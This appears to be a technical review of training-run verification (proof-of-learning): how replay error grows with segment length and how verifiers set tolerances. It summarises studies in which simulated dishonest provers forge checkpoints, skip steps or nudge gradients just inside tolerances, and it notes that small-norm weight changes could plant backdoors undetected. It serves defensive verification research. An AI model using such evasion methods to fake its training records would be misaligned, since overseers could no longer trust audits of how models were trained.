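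In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) compared several methods on nine chemistry data sets. Their runs differed in the training data, which they resampled each time. Two single networks disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test examples, although their accuracies differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 points on average.

| Method | Difference between runs | Effect |
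|---|---|---|
| Codistillation of two networks | Retraining | 35% smaller difference in predictions |
| Ensemble of two networks | Retraining | Similar to codistillation |
| Five networks, each trained on its own resample (bagging) | Resampled data | 40% to 54% less churn |
| Five networks trained on the same resample | Resampled data | No consistent reduction |
| Two networks trained on different resamples to agree with each other | Resampled data | Churn on one data set fell from 16.1% to 5.7% |

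The first two results are close to what averaging two independent networks should achieve. The ordinary ensemble in the fourth row failed because all five of its networks were trained on the same resample, so averaging them could not remove differences caused by the choice of data. This problem doesn't arise when runs differ only in rounding, because the data are the same and an ensemble averages out the variation that causes the churn.

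*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) notes that two small ensembles from the same training procedure can still give different answers when their average is close to the point where the label changes. The paper also reports tests of ensembles of fine-tuned language models in a system that sends unstable predictions to a human expert. The ensembles let far fewer wrong predictions through unchecked than a single model did, and experts had to review only moderately more cases. Prastalo and Jablonka found that a single extra retraining can also identify unstable predictions. Reviewing the 30% of examples it ranked least stable caught 58% to 100% of the changed labels.

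Test-time augmentation averages one network's predictions over several versions of an input, such as flipped or slightly shifted copies of a picture. The method needs no second training run and can remove disagreements that depend on a picture's exact position, but not those where two networks predict different labels for every copy.

If the aim is to match one particular earlier model, the new model can learn partly from its predictions. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, replace each training label with a mixture:

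$$\text{target} = \lambda \times \text{correct label} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{earlier model's probabilities}$$

Suppose a picture shows a dog and the earlier model gave 70% to "cat" and 30% to "dog". With $\lambda = 0.5$, the new model's target is 65% dog and 35% cat. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for a suitable $\lambda$, training on such targets gives approximately the same solution as minimising the error under a fixed limit on churn. For the proof, they measure churn by differences between probabilities, because the number of changed labels is hard to optimise directly. In their experiments, the method outperformed several earlier methods on fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers.

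### Benchmark scores as evidence of a faithful replay

For the 14-layer ResNet, a verifier who repeats a training run and compares benchmark scores instead of weights can't reliably tell whether the original run used the same seed. Two runs that differ only in rounding typically end about 0.3 points apart in accuracy, and two runs with different seeds about 0.4. A verifier who accepts a gap of one point would pass nearly every honest repeat, but also about 99% of runs with other seeds. A smaller tolerance would reject honest repeats and runs with other seeds at almost the same rate.

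Comparing two runs' individual predictions gives more information than comparing their scores, but after a full run, neither comparison can reliably tell whether the runs differed only in rounding or in their seeds. In one network, rounding caused almost as much churn as changing every seed, so no churn threshold can reliably separate the two cases.

A short replay should end with a model that agrees with the original on almost every input, so high churn would be a warning sign. Low churn would be only weak evidence that the prover took the declared training steps. With 10,000 test inputs, a verifier cannot detect churn below 0.01%, and many changes to the weights are too small to alter even one label. A dishonest prover could also skip the declared steps and use distillation to train a model that imitates the expected answers.

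The saved state also includes the optimizer's running averages, which the model doesn't use to answer questions. A prover could replace them with false values without changing any benchmark answer, so a verifier has to compare the saved states themselves.

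## How replay error grows with the length of the replayed segment

Even an honest replay ends some distance from the prover's saved state, and that distance depends on how many steps the verifier repeats. Jia and colleagues first measured this distance systematically in 2021. The error was about a thousandth of the distance between unrelated networks after one replayed step, and almost as large as that distance after a whole run. They reported much less about the lengths in between, which later work has only partly covered.

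### What the prover records and the verifier repeats

The idea of checking a run piece by piece is slightly older. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed that a prover save checkpoints and hash the training data, so that a verifier could check the transition from one checkpoint to the next. Jia and colleagues worked out a full procedure, meant for settling disputes over who trained a model and for checking work done by untrusted contractors. The prover logs four things:

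- the weights, every $k$ steps
- the list of examples in each batch
- a hash of those examples
- the settings in force at each step, such as the learning rate

The prover encrypts this log for the verifier, signs it, and can publish a time-stamped signature.

The verifier has no earlier checkpoint from which to reproduce the starting weights, so it tests whether each layer looks like a random draw from the declared distribution. On average, a small ResNet failed this test after seven updates, and a larger one failed after a single update. If training began from an existing model, the prover needs a log for that model too.

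The verifier then calculates how far the weights moved in each segment and replays the segments with the largest movements in every epoch. Honest updates tend to be small, so a faked jump in the weights should be among the largest movements. Replaying one 10-step segment per epoch, in a run of 200 epochs with 390 steps each, covers only 2.6% of the steps, but each training example has a 99.4% chance of appearing in at least one replayed segment.

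### Three definitions

The reproduction error of a segment is the distance between the state that the prover saved, $W_{t+k}$, and the state that the replay reaches, $W'_{t+k}$:

$$\varepsilon(t) = d(W_{t+k},\, W'_{t+k})$$

The reference distance, $d_{\text{ref}}$, is the distance between two finished networks with the same architecture and training data but different starting weights and batches. The normalised error is the largest reproduction error in the run, divided by the reference distance:

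$$\frac{\max_t \varepsilon(t)}{d_{\text{ref}}}$$

Figures for different segment lengths are not quite comparable, because each is the maximum error over all segments of that length. A run of 78,000 steps contains 78,000 one-step segments but only one full-length segment. The one-step figure is therefore the largest of 78,000 errors, and a typical one-step error may be much smaller.

The replay also starts from the same weights as the original, whereas the two reference networks do not. Some effect of the shared start can last to the end of training, so the normalised error may level off below 1 even if the replay and the original moved in unrelated directions.

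### The measured errors

Jia and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Both runs lasted 200 epochs of 390 steps. They measured the distance between two sets of weights in four ways: the sum of the absolute differences, the Euclidean distance, the largest single difference, and one minus the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors. The table gives the normalised errors, with the CIFAR-100 results in the lower half. "Deterministic" refers to a PyTorch setting that forces repeatable methods.

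| Network and distance | One step | Whole run | Whole run, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, sum of differences | 0.001 | 0.974 | 0.582 |
| ResNet-20, Euclidean | 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-20, largest difference | 0.001 | 0.769 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, cosine | 0.000 | 0.914 | 0.460 |
| ResNet-50, sum of differences | 0.002 | 0.903 | 0.903 |
| ResNet-50, Euclidean | 0.002 | 0.815 | 0.816 |
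| ResNet-50, largest difference | 0.004 | 0.532 | 0.510 |
| ResNet-50, cosine | 0.000 | 0.383 | 0.384 |

Jia and colleagues plot the error for segments of intermediate length but give few numbers. They state that replaying one epoch at a time kept the error well below that of a whole run. For ResNet-20, the one-epoch error was also lower than the whole-run error in deterministic mode, so the worst Euclidean error over an epoch of 390 steps was below about 0.57.

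We can't infer a growth rate from that bound. The error over an epoch can't be much larger than the distance the weights travel in that epoch, so it could have stayed below 0.57 either because gaps grew slowly or because they grew quickly and reached this limit.

### Why the one-step error is surprisingly large

An error of 0.001 is tiny compared with the distance between unrelated networks, but it may not be negligible compared with the length of one training step. For ResNet-20, that Euclidean distance was 71.4, so the one-step error was about 0.07. In the ResNet-20 of Kwok and colleagues, one step on a different batch moved the weights by about 0.01 to 0.1. Dividing the error by the distance moved in the segment, as Nguyen and colleagues do, would show whether the replay had followed the original step closely.

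Rounding within one step should produce a far smaller error. In the billion-weight language model that Chang and colleagues reran, the gap after one step was about two millionths of the distance between unrelated runs, though the learning rate may still have been very low then.

Jia and colleagues mention saving the weights in 16 bits to halve the storage, which would explain part of the difference. Momentum could explain more, because the published procedure logs the training settings but does not list the running totals of past gradients. If the training used momentum and the replay began with those totals at zero, the replay's first step would be much too short. The one-step figure also has a stated uncertainty of 0.001, which is as large as the figure itself. It is safer to treat the figure as the error of this procedure than as a measurement of rounding noise.

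The same doubt affects a test in which Jia and colleagues varied the learning rate while replaying 12 steps at a time. The error rose significantly only at a learning rate of 1, which they attribute to unstable training. This agrees with the results from the small networks, where differences grew exponentially once the learning rate was high enough. But if all the error came from rounding in the gradients, a learning rate ten times lower should have made the error about ten times smaller. Below 1, the learning rate had no significant effect, which suggests that some of the error had another source or that the differences were too small to see.

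Twelve steps are also too few to detect moderate amplification. At the 5% to 9% growth per step estimated for the start of Chang and colleagues' run, a gap would only double or triple in 12 steps.

### What the deterministic setting did

The deterministic setting lowered the whole-run error for ResNet-20 but made no difference for ResNet-50. Jia and colleagues suggest that most of the noise in the larger network came from operations the setting does not control.

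A difference in hardware could also explain the large error. In *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) report that the original training and the replay ran on different machines. The setting makes a GPU repeat its own results, but it doesn't make different types of GPU round the same way. If the machines had different types of GPU, one would expect a large error.

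The improvement for ResNet-20 is harder to interpret because its accuracy fell by more than one percentage point in deterministic mode. Changing the order of addition should not cause such a drop. In the ImageNet networks of Zhuang and colleagues, average accuracy was practically the same with and without repeatable arithmetic. Deterministic mode may therefore have changed something else about the training.

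The figures in the table also suggest this. For two weight vectors of equal length $n$ at an angle $\theta$, the squared Euclidean distance is $2n^2(1 - \cos\theta)$. If all the networks have weight vectors of similar length, the square of the normalised Euclidean error should match the normalised cosine error. The two values are close for the ordinary ResNet-20 runs, at 0.912 and 0.914. For the deterministic runs they are 0.324 and 0.460, which is consistent with those networks having shorter weight vectors. If so, part of the apparent improvement could be a change of scale. The ResNet-50 figures don't match in either mode, with 0.66 and 0.38, so the cosine values there may come from a different calculation.

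### Whole runs that do reproduce

The claim that it is "impossible for a verifier to reproduce an entire training sequence" is wrong as a general statement. Jia and colleagues reach this conclusion, and *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) repeats it, citing them and attributing the impossibility to irreducible hardware noise.

Srivastava and colleagues obtained identical results from repeated runs on one type of GPU. When runs used different types of GPU, the distance between their weights grew during training, even with the same seed and software version and with deterministic settings.

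One of their tests is close to the experiment that led to the claim. They trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs on 50,000 images in batches of 64, or about 78,000 steps, as many as in the runs of Jia and colleagues. When the second machine used the recorded rounding directions, the two runs ended with identical weights for every pairing of GPU types. It had to correct only about 25 roundings per step. When they computed in 64 bits and rounded to 32 without these corrections, the runs diverged.

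Restarting from a checkpoint need not introduce an error either. *ZOCheck* (2026) tests a system for recovering from crashes while fine-tuning language models with an unusual method that estimates the gradient from loss values alone. The tests interrupted a run either one or three times, resumed it, and hashed all the weights after every step. Over the full run, the largest difference from an uninterrupted run was exactly zero.

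Other whole runs have also matched, including Thomas's repeat of a small language model's training run on a different machine of the same type. But the 2021 claim is usually true when the parties have not prepared for exact replay.

When honest replays match exactly, the error is zero for a segment of any length. *Verde* (2025) uses this to settle disputes between two parties who claim to have run the same training. A referee compares hashes of their checkpoints to find the first checkpoint that differs. The parties then rerun only the segment leading up to it, saving checkpoints more often, and repeat this until they isolate a single step. With 100 checkpoints at each level, they rerun about 1% of the training.

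### What the entropy theorem proves

Jia and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for replaying short segments. They treat each training step as an ordinary update plus random noise $z$ from hardware and software, and calculate the entropy of the whole training trajectory. Entropy measures how many possibilities are open. One toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and 1,000 independent tosses have 1,000 bits. If $w_t$ is known, the only uncertainty about $w_{t+1}$ is the noise, so every step adds the same amount:

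$$H(w_0, \dots, w_T) = H(w_0) + T\,H(z)$$

The entropy of the trajectory therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps. Jia and colleagues infer from this that exact reproduction gets harder as training gets longer, and that a verifier should check short segments.

The theorem rests on three premises:

1. **The next state depends only on the current one.** This is true if the state includes the optimizer's running averages and if both parties know the batches and settings.
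2. **The same rule applies at every step.** Changes in the learning rate and the batches break this premise, but the formula doesn't need it. It only needs every step to add the same amount of entropy.
3. **The noise is independent from step to step and always has the same distribution.** This is the weak point. Rounding errors follow from the numbers being added and the order of addition, and they change as the weights change.

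Under the third premise, the noise on a machine that repeats its own results exactly is fully determined once the starting state is known. Its entropy is zero, so there is no entropy to grow with the length of the segment. But two such machines that round differently can start from the same state and end far apart, even though each has only one possible trajectory. The replay error can therefore be large when the entropy is zero, so one cannot be used as a measure of the other.

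Even if all three premises hold, the theorem does not give the size of the error. Suppose that at every step the replay's rounding differs from the original's by either +10⁻⁸ or −10⁻⁸, with equal probability. After 1,000 steps, the replay could have taken any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ paths, so the entropy is 1,000 bits. The entropy is the same whether training shrinks or enlarges gaps, but the typical gap is about 20,000 times larger at a growth factor of 1.01 than at 0.99.

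Making the noise a million times larger would not change the entropy either, because each step would still have two equally likely outcomes. The theorem counts the possible paths without measuring how far apart they are, so a verifier can't use it to decide how many steps are safe to replay.

The count does matter for the scheme's other purpose, which is to prove who trained a model. If the noise really is random, nobody can predict the exact sequence of checkpoints, so having that sequence is evidence of having done the training. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes the intermediate states as secret information that only the honest trainer has. The argument for short segments has to be based on the measured errors rather than the count.

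### Why one segment does not inherit another's error

A long training run does not make its later segments harder to replay, because each replay starts from the prover's saved state, which already includes any earlier rounding errors.

Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by 1.01 and adds new noise of 10⁻⁸. Replaying the first 390 steps then gives a typical error of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. If the verifier loads the prover's second checkpoint and replays the next 390 steps, the typical error is again 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. If the verifier instead continues from the end of its first replay, the typical error grows to 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, about 48 times as large. If it continued this way through all 200 epochs, the error would reach its maximum long before the end.

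Measurements in *OVIG* support this. Its tests replayed honest fine-tuning on ten types of GPU and compared the gradients at the end of each segment. The one-step tests used the first 100 steps to set limits on how much the gradients could differ. In each test, at most 0.43% of the replays over the next 3,000 honest steps exceeded those limits. For a language model with 4 billion weights, the tests also used segments of 200 and 400 steps. The limits on absolute differences were practically the same whether they were set from the first 2,000 steps or from all 16,000. If errors had carried over from segment to segment, the later replays would have exceeded the early limits.

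Restarting removes the accumulated gap but does not make training less sensitive, so a segment from a phase when gaps grow quickly can still end with a large error. In *OVIG*, differences between honest runs were typically larger early in training.

The risk of rejecting an honest prover grows with the number of checks, even though replay errors don't add up from one segment to the next. Jia and colleagues multiply the chances of passing each check to get the chance of passing them all. If an honest prover passes each check 99.9% of the time and the checks are independent, it passes all 200 checks only 82% of the time.

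If every check passes, each saved state follows from the one before it, up to the tolerance. The verifier might still have ended with a different model by training from the beginning, because rounding could lead an equally honest run to a different sequence of states. The checks are enough to verify the prover's declaration, which consists of a procedure and a particular sequence of states.

### Measurements since 2021

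Later work shows that the error for a given segment length depends heavily on the hardware. Fang and colleagues compared their original curve with one from a paper that attacked the scheme, where the errors were about ten times smaller. In their own tests, they could reduce the error that much only by running both the training and the replay on one machine. Deterministic settings were not enough when the two ran on different machines. They infer that the attack paper's experiments ran on a single machine. An error curve is therefore little use to a verifier unless it was measured on a similar pair of machines.

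Chang and colleagues were not studying verification, but their experiment provides the most detailed numbers for different lengths. Each of their reruns is in effect a replay that begins at step 0. The error was about 1.4% of the distance between unrelated networks after 100 steps and about 85% after 2,500 steps. A verifier who tested replays of 100 steps would expect an error of about 35% at 2,500 steps if they assumed that error grows in proportion to length, and only 7% if they assumed $\sqrt{k}$ growth. The start of training is probably close to the worst case, because the networks of Kwok and colleagues were most sensitive there. But the small language model of Liu and colleagues was sometimes most sensitive much later, so the error in the first segment isn't a guaranteed upper limit for later segments.

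*OVIG* covers the widest range of lengths, from 1 to 4,000 steps, but it does not report how the distance between weights in honest replays changes with length. It gives indirect evidence by testing a check in the style of Jia and colleagues that uses the largest honest Euclidean distance as its threshold. A simulated cheat altered the gradient with a small push towards chosen wrong answers, as strong as the threshold allowed. On the 4-billion-weight language model, the cheat changed the chosen answers in 0% of cases with one-step segments, 13% with 100 steps, 31% with 400 and 100% with 2,000. On a 152-layer image classifier, it succeeded in 60% of cases even with one-step segments.

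The rising success rates suggest that honest errors grew with the length of the segment, and that the threshold grew with them. But the rates don't measure the errors directly, because success also depends on how easily a small perturbation can change an answer.

The gradient differences in *OVIG* can't simply be converted into weight distances either, because a large gap between weights in a flat direction can change the gradient less than a small gap in a steep one. An error measured through gradients can therefore grow at a different rate from the distance between the two sets of weights.

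## Setting the tolerance when honest error grows

A verifier who can't replay a segment bit for bit has to decide how large a mismatch to accept. For a segment of $k$ steps, the tolerance $\tau$ has to lie between two values:

$$E_{\text{honest}}(k) < \tau(k) < D_{\text{min}}(k)$$

Here $E_{\text{honest}}(k)$ is the largest error that honest replays of that length produce, and $D_{\text{min}}(k)$ is the smallest error caused by a deviation the verifier wants to catch. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, likewise makes the tolerance depend on the reproduction noise and the number of steps.

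The number of steps matters because honest error can grow throughout the segment, while a deviation in the last step has no time to grow. Suppose that each step adds noise of 10⁻⁸ and multiplies existing gaps by 1.05. In a 50-step segment, the honest error is about 4 × 10⁻⁷, so a deviation that moves the weights by 10⁻⁴ in the last step is easy to detect. In a segment of about 165 steps, the honest error is as large as the deviation, and no tolerance can separate them. The verifier then has to shorten the segments, reduce the noise or give up on catching deviations of that size.

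If the noise is removed entirely, the verifier can set the tolerance to zero. Xia and colleagues used bit-exact fine-tuning and lost almost no accuracy, as their models with 7 and 8 billion weights scored within 0.011 percentage points of models trained with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic.

### Why the reference distance is too generous

Jia and colleagues require only that the tolerance be above the largest honest error and below the reference distance, which is the distance between two independently trained networks. A saved state within this tolerance of the replayed one is closer to it than an unrelated network would be, but the prover may still not have done the training in that segment.

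The reference distance for the ResNet-20 was 71.4. Suppose a verifier sets the tolerance at a tenth of that, about 7, and honest training moves the weights by 2 during a segment. A prover who did no training could save the starting state as the end state, and the segment would pass because the error would be only 2.

Jia and colleagues also suggest a stricter rule of thumb, setting the tolerance at the average size of a few training updates. This is still generous for short segments, because in a one-step segment the tolerance would be about as large as the update itself. It may be too strict for long segments, where honest error can grow larger than one update. They say the verifier should calibrate the tolerance before checking anything, since it depends on the hardware, the model, the data, the checkpoint interval and the training settings. They add that a law could prescribe acceptable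 ranges, but with so many dependencies it would be easier to prescribe the calibration procedure than a number.

### Measuring error against movement

The example of the idle prover suggests a better yardstick, the distance that the weights move during the segment. Nguyen and colleagues use

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{w} - w' \rVert}{\lVert \hat{w} - w \rVert}$$

where $w$ is the saved state at the start, $w'$ the saved state at the end, and $\hat{w}$ the state that the replay reaches. An exact match gives 0. A prover who saves the starting state again gets exactly 1, however far the weights should have moved. Any useful tolerance on this scale is therefore below 1, and usually far below it.

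*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* divides by the average of the movement the prover declared and the movement in the replay. The idle prover gets 2 on that scale, so values from the two schemes aren't directly comparable.

Scaling also helps when the learning rate changes. A lower rate shrinks both the steps and the rounding errors that reach the weights through the gradient, so a fixed tolerance that was reasonable early in training might exceed the whole movement of a late segment. The ratio of error to movement is steadier, but it still varies because amplification and the rounding of the stored weights don't shrink in the same proportion.

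### A tolerance from the verifier's own run

Nguyen and colleagues tested this approach in 2026 on three kinds of small network: a classifier for particle physics data, a convolutional network that tells cats from dogs, and an autoencoder for handwritten digits. They tested each kind at about 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 weights. The verifier first trains its own network by the declared recipe, on 30% of the prover's data. It then replays 50-step segments of that run and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error. The tolerance is never set below 0.0001, because if the replays matched exactly, ten times zero would leave no room for rounding error.

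For the convolutional network, the tolerance ranged from 5% to 84% of the segment's movement, depending on the verifier's run. The worst honest error was therefore between 0.5% and about 8% of that movement after only 50 steps, and the rest of the tolerance was safety margin.

Because of that margin, this verifier accepted one incomplete segment. The prover had stopped training after 35 of the 50 steps and saved the weights it had. The error was 0.58, below the verifier's tolerance of 0.65.

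With 15 of the 50 steps missing, the measured error was 0.58. This is close to the $\sqrt{15/50}$, or 0.55, expected if steps point in unrelated directions, because the distance then grows with the square root of their number. If all the steps had pointed the same way, the error would have been 0.30. By the same square-root reasoning, a verifier with a tolerance of 0.84 might accept a segment with about 35 steps missing. A single missing step gives an error of about 0.14, which a verifier with a tolerance of 0.05 would detect.

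The scheme rejected no honest runs of the physics classifier or the autoencoder. It rejected 4.4% of the honest runs of the convolutional network, about 3% because of the replay check and the rest because of a separate check of gradient statistics. The replay check covered ten segments of each run, and an honest run failed it only if the error in at least one segment was at least ten times the worst that the verifier had seen in its own run.

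An unlucky calibration probably caused some of these failures. At 300,000 weights, the replay check rejected three honest runs. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test twice with newly trained verifier networks and the same provers, and the check rejected none. A single reference run evidently gives an unreliable estimate of the worst honest error.

A tighter tolerance wouldn't have prevented most of the scheme's other mistakes. When a prover invented the last 10% of a run, between 31% and 47% of the runs passed, depending on the kind of network. For the convolutional network, 22 of 45 such runs passed the replay check. In 21 of those 22, none of the ten sampled segments fell in the invented part. Catching 95% of such runs would require sampling 29 segments. The scheme caught every run in which the prover flipped the signs of some gradients or falsified some of the training data, because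 those changes affected every segment.

Calibration was also slow. Checking one run took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training it again, mostly because of the verifier's reference run, whereas replaying the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. A verifier can use the same reference run to check several runs with the same recipe, but even one would hardly be practical for a large language model. The verifier also replays its own training on its own machine, so the calibration doesn't include error from differences between its hardware and the prover's.

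### How much margin to add

The worst error in a calibration is a poor tolerance without a margin. Suppose the verifier has measured $n$ honest errors and will check $q$ more honest segments of the same kind. Any of the $n + q$ errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that at least one new error exceeds all the old ones is

$$\frac{q}{n+q}$$

With 20 calibration segments and ten checks, the verifier would reject a third of honest provers. Reducing this to 1% without a margin would take 990 calibration segments.

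Multiplying the worst error by a safety factor takes less work, but how much protection the factor gives depends on the length of the segment. If gaps grow by 3% per step in the calibration segments and by 10% in another honest segment, with the same noise at every step, the error in the other segment is about 15 times larger after 50 steps, which is more than a safety factor of ten covers. Over 2,000 steps, even growth rates of 0.1% and 0.3% produce errors that differ by more than 30 times. A factor that works for short segments can therefore fail for long ones. The verifier has to calibrate at the segment length it will use and include segments with different growth rates.

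Another option is to derive the tolerance from the rules of floating-point arithmetic, which limit the rounding error of each operation. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking neural network computations, combines these limits with measured percentiles of each operation's error, and settles a dispute by narrowing it down to one operation. This approach suits a single step better than a long segment, because a guaranteed limit on the error after hundreds of steps would have to assume that the rounding errors all push in the fastest-growing direction, which is very unlikely. The resulting tolerance could exceed the segment's movement.

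Adding a margin to the tolerance to avoid false rejections also makes it easier for a dishonest prover to pass. Nguyen and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that forged training logs have passed replay checks with fixed tolerances.

### Comparing gradients across ten types of GPU

*OVIG* (2026) takes a different approach to both calibration and measurement. The calibration has four steps:

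1. Train honestly for a few segments and save the state at the end of each.
2. Replay every segment from its saved start on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD.
3. Compute the gradient at the saved end state and at each replayed one, using the same batch, and record the largest difference for every weight, both in absolute terms and relative to the size of the gradient.
4. Sort these differences, take 23 percentiles from the 1st to the 100th, and multiply them by a safety factor of 3.

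A segment passes only if both the absolute and relative differences between the verifier's and prover's gradients stay within the limits at all 23 percentiles.

Comparing gradients is useful because a gap between two sets of weights changes the gradient in proportion to the curvature in that direction. A gap of 0.001 changes the gradient by 0.01 where the curvature is 10, but by only 0.00001 where the curvature is 0.01. The distance between the weights is the same in both cases, even though the gap in the high-curvature direction affects the loss far more.

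The percentiles show how the differences are distributed, which a single norm can't do. If a million gradient entries each differ by 10⁻⁸, the norm of the difference is 10⁻⁵. The norm is the same if one entry differs by 10⁻⁵ and the others match exactly, but the 100th percentile, which is the largest difference, is then a thousand times larger.

To save time, the check can use a random sample of the entries, drawn after the prover has committed to the saved states. For a layer with 24.9 million weights, sampling 200,000 entries cut the time for the percentile calculation from 7.3 seconds to 0.04 seconds and barely changed the limits. But the sample contains only 0.8% of the entries, so it would usually miss a change to only a handful of them.

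### False rejections and simple shortcuts

The one-step tests in which at most 0.43% of honest replays exceeded the limits did not use the safety factor. *OVIG* also reports tests in which a verifier reused limits measured in a different setting, this time with the factor of 3. Each of these tests covered 1,000 honest one-step training segments of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights.

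| What changed after calibration | Most false rejections per 1,000 segments |
|---|---|
| Verifier's GPU (three NVIDIA types) | 0 |
| Which layers the fine-tuning adapted | 1 |
| Maximum length of the input text | 1 |
| Training data | 11 |

The 11 rejections came from applying limits measured on mathematics problems to fine-tuning on general instructions. Limits measured on the instructions caused no rejections on the mathematics problems. A rate of 1.1% is low for one segment, but an honest prover whose audit included 25 independent checks would fail at least one about 24% of the time. Calibrating on the data that the prover declares is safer.

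For simple shortcuts, the gap between honest error and deviation was very wide. In these tests the prover left out a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, computed in 16 bits when it had declared 32, or altered part of the input. The check caught every case at segment lengths from 1 to 4,000 steps. In one-step segments, the differences were typically between 700 and 2.4 million times the limits, depending on the model and the shortcut. A verifier concerned only with such shortcuts could use a safety factor much larger than 3.

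### Targeted changes that fit inside the tolerance

A harder case is *OVIG*'s simulated cheat, which pushes the gradient towards chosen wrong answers as strongly as the check allows. For each model, the test used the 100 correctly answered examples with the lowest confidence, so their answers were the easiest to change. The first three columns of results give the share of answers that changed when the check limited weight distance to the largest distance between honest replays.

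| Steps per segment | Qwen3-4B, weight distance | BERT-large, weight distance | ResNet-152, weight distance | All three, gradient percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 400 | 31% | 11% | 100% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% | 0% |

With a weight-distance tolerance, longer segments gave the prover more room to deviate in all three models, though the increase varied widely. For the ResNet, the honest error after a single step was already large enough that a prover could change most of the chosen answers within the tolerance. Even the tightest tolerance that honest replays can meet may therefore fail to rule out a particular deviation.

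With one-step segments of Qwen3-4B, both checks prevented every change, but the gradient check still did better. The strongest push that passed it was about a hundred times weaker than the strongest that passed the weight-distance check. If anything, the comparison favoured the weight-distance check, because its limit was the maximum itself, without the safety factor of 3 included in the gradient check's limits. Zero changes in 100 examples is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, although these were the easiest answers to change.

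Scores on ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the manipulation. In a separate test without any limit on the push, the prover changed all ten chosen answers, and the ResNet's accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

These results come from fine-tuning, where training starts from a finished model. The main tests on Qwen3-4B checked a layer with about 25 million weights, or about 0.6% of the model. A test with about a billion trainable weights included only honest replays. No comparable tests exist for pre-training, where Chang and colleagues showed that honest runs of a billion-weight model can separate quickly near the start.

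The same people designed the check and the attacks. A different attacker might look for weight changes that hardly affect the gradient on the comparison batch, and *OVIG* expressly limits its claims to deviations that show up in the gradient. It also leaves out attacks on the optimizer's stored averages. The 0% column is therefore good evidence of protection against one kind of targeted change, but it doesn't guarantee protection against others.

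### Tolerances that change during training

Honest error varies during training, so a single tolerance is usually too loose for some segments or too strict for others. *OVIG* typically found the largest honest differences early in training. Limits based on those differences rarely reject later honest segments, but they are looser than necessary at the end. If the honest error falls to a tenth of its early value, a limit of three times the early error is 30 times the late error. Looseness at the end is a problem because no further training follows to shrink a change made in the last segment.

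Simply tightening the tolerance over time would also be risky, because an honest segment could fail if sensitivity peaked late, as it did in some runs of Liu and colleagues' small language model.

*SENTINEL* (2026) adjusts its thresholds to recent data instead. It checks training shared among many untrusted machines by comparing each submitted gradient with a running average of earlier ones, without replaying any of the training. During a warm-up period, it collects the deviations of valid submissions. It then keeps adjusting the thresholds to hold false rejections at a chosen rate, such as under 1%. It bans a machine immediately for a deviation 100 times the threshold and keeps a count of smaller violations.

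Replay checks could use a similar rule. If the thresholds depend on submissions that passed, though, a dishonest prover can influence them by repeatedly staying just inside the limit. The verifier can avoid this by setting the thresholds only from differences between its own replays.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* does something similar for individual segments. Its example is a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. In the simulated fraud, the prover secretly added data to the first, tenth or last segment, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% of program code. The verifier replayed the declared data several times and used the distances between those honest replays as a guide to the tolerance for that segment. Replaying exposed even the small additions, so honest error after 1,000 steps was still smaller than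 the effect of this kind of fraud.

The same method can also handle borderline results. If a segment fails, the verifier can replay it a few more times and check whether the prover's saved state lies clearly outside the cluster of replayed states. This takes several replays instead of one, but only for the segments in doubt, and it doesn't require a reference run of the whole training. At least some of the replays have to run on the type of machine the prover used, to account for differences in hardware.

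Such local calibration can lower the tolerance to the honest error of each segment, but no further. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* acknowledges that its checks can't detect small-norm changes to the weights, which might be enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden response to a particular input).

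## Choosing the distance between checkpoints

Saving fewer checkpoints takes less storage but lengthens the segments between them, and honest error grows with segment length. For any tolerance, there is therefore a maximum segment length at which honest provers can still pass. This maximum depends far more on how the error grows than on the tolerance.

### The longest segment for a given tolerance

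Solving the earlier noise formula for $k$ gives the number of steps after which the typical honest error reaches the tolerance $\tau$:

$$k_{\max} = \frac{\ln\!\left[1 + (\tau/\sigma)^2\,(g^2-1)\right]}{2\ln g}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical size of the random noise at each step, and the growth factor $g$ is above 1. Without amplification, the limit is $(\tau/\sigma)^2$ steps for random noise and $\tau/b$ steps for a constant bias $b$. The table uses a noise or bias of 10⁻⁸ per step.

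| How honest error grows | Longest segment, tolerance 10⁻³ | Longest segment, tolerance 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified by 5% per step | 210 steps | 260 steps |
| Amplified by 1% per step | 960 steps | 1,190 steps |
| Amplified by 0.1% per step | 8,400 steps | 10,700 steps |
| Constant bias, no amplification | 100,000 steps | 1 million steps |
| Random noise, no amplification | 10 billion steps | 1 trillion steps |

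If differences grow by 1% per step, making the tolerance ten times looser adds only about 230 steps to the distance between checkpoints, because an existing difference grows tenfold in that time. Without amplification, the same change makes the distance 100 times longer for random noise and 10 times longer for a constant bias.

Only the ratio of tolerance to noise matters, so making the arithmetic ten times more precise also adds just 230 steps at 1% growth. For the same reason, a verifier who wants the typical honest error to stay below a tenth of the tolerance only has to shorten the segment from 960 steps to about 730.

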